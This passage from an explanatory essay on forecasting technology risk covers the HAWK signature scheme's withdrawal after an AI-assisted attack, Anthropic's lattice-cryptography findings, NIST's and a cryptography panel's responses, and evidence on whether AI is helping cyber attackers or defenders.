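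The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Breaking the smallest version should have taken about 2⁶⁴ steps, and the attack cut this to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions were still impractical to break. But to restore the intended security, HAWK's designers would have had to double the size of its keys, and small keys were much of its appeal. They withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026).

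Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that his team had gone "one step too far" in pursuit of efficiency. Another person reached similar results later the same week.

A forecast in May that HAWK would become a standard would have been wrong within eleven weeks. HAWK's failure would not have counted against a forecast about quantum-resistant encryption as a group, because no one was using HAWK and the review was meant to find such weaknesses. Penicillin raised the same difficulty, since the verdict on the single drug differed from the verdict on antibiotics. A forward entry should name the particular scheme, because otherwise an enthusiast can always fall back on the group when one member fails.

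The results Anthropic published on 30 November concern more important schemes. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one of the four papers describes how a quantum computer could attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the related standard for signatures. The other three support the security of lattice encryption.

The new attack matters because the number of steps it takes grows more slowly as the lattice gets bigger. Suppose an older attack takes 2ⁿ steps, where n measures the size of the lattice. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². If a new attack takes n to the power log₂ n steps, the same doubling raises the number only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, so bigger lattices add much less security than people thought.

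These formulas are simplified, and the real attack needs enormous additional computing resources. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need far fewer resources, and even they are infeasible in practice. The stronger versions of the standards also add more components to the lattice while keeping n at 256.

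The panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and can't say whether the improvements will threaten the standards. It still advises organisations to keep replacing their old encryption, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. It also wants them to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and to build systems that let them swap schemes quickly. This advice is much like the renewal plan that would have improved the verdict on antibiotics.

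On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. NIST chose those standards, so its confidence alone would be weak evidence, but the panel's estimates also support that confidence.

So far, the example shows that people can sometimes foresee a threat and have a defence ready early, since no quantum computer can yet break the encryption in use. Nobody knows yet whether the defence will hold, or whether people will adopt it in time. Spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they have a quantum computer that can break the encryption. If an organisation's messages must stay secret for ten years and it takes three years to change its encryption, it has to start 13 years before such a computer arrives.

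Sandberg's forecast may also turn out right for a reason he didn't give. He named quantum computers as the threat, but the two AI firms are hurrying because AI models found weaknesses in the older mathematics. The new standards don't have those weaknesses. An entry that listed only quantum computers would leave this benefit out under direct harm, although the benefit would count towards whole-system risk.

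### AI and the balance in computer security

Forecasting whether AI will help attackers or defenders online is harder. Lohn went through nine arguments for an attacker's advantage, nine for a defender's and 48 other features of cyber conflict. He found that AI would improve some aspects, worsen others and leave some unchanged, so the forecast "AI will favour attackers" is too vague to score.

In September 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, published a judgement about the balance at that time. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) concluded that AI had on balance helped defenders, because it let them do more of their work automatically and respond to attacks at once. It gave three reasons why this might change:

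- The best AI models were becoming expensive to run. If a thorough search of one program costs $10,000, a company with 500 programs has to spend $5 million, while an attacker can pick one program and spend $10,000. (The prices are invented.)
- AI might soon carry out whole attacks without human help, at a speed that people can't match.
- AI makes mistakes, and these matter less to an attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage than to a hospital that has to keep its computers running.

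Fourteen months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI since September 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the tools as sets of AI agents that search tirelessly, learn from their failures and cost little to run. Developers had designed this software to let organisations test their own defences, so an assessor who looked only at its purpose would have called it defensive. To answer the question about asymmetric use, the assessor would also have had to consider what happens when criminals have it.

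The NCSC also said that the attackers weren't exploiting new kinds of weakness, that their tools were noisy and so easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. So AI has made attacks cheaper, but careful organisations may still be able to stop them affordably. One of the agency's technical chiefs expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

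AI is also finding flaws faster than people can easily deal with them, as Anthropic acknowledged in July 2026. The usual procedures rely on people to sort the reports, confirm that each flaw is real and then repair it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that a defender closes every flaw it finds. If an attacker and a defender each find 90 out of 100 flaws, the attacker is left with about 9 it can still use. If the defender has so far repaired only a tenth of the flaws it found, the attacker has about 82. The difference should shrink as the software's maintainers catch up on repairs, unless AI keeps finding new flaws faster than they can fix them.

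The share of known flaws that attackers exploit can stay steady while attacks increase, so it is an unreliable measure of who is ahead. If attackers exploit 1% of known flaws and the number of known flaws doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, they exploit 1,000 flaws instead of 500. The result can also depend heavily on the month in which it is measured. In early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with discoveries, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC published its report of more attacks.

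CNAS was probably right about the period before September 2025, and events in 2026 can't refute a judgement about earlier years. Its warning that AI might come to favour attackers looks better supported now, but it gave no probability or date, so no one can give it a Brier score. The evidence from 2026 suggests that attackers have gained for now, at least against organisations with poor security. It can't show who will be ahead once maintainers have cleared the backlog and automatic defences have improved.

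The NCSC's own forecasts come closer to what a forward test needs. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. British intelligence analysts conventionally use that phrase for a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. An 85% forecast that comes true scores about 0.02, but this one was easy because attacks were already rising when the agency published it.

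NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 announcement, makes a bolder forecast that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. To make the forecast scorable, the agency would have to add a probability and define "AI-powered". It might specify an attack in which AI agents carry out most of the steps and cut off electricity, water or hospital services for at least a day. Somebody could then check at the end of November 2028 whether such an attack had happened.
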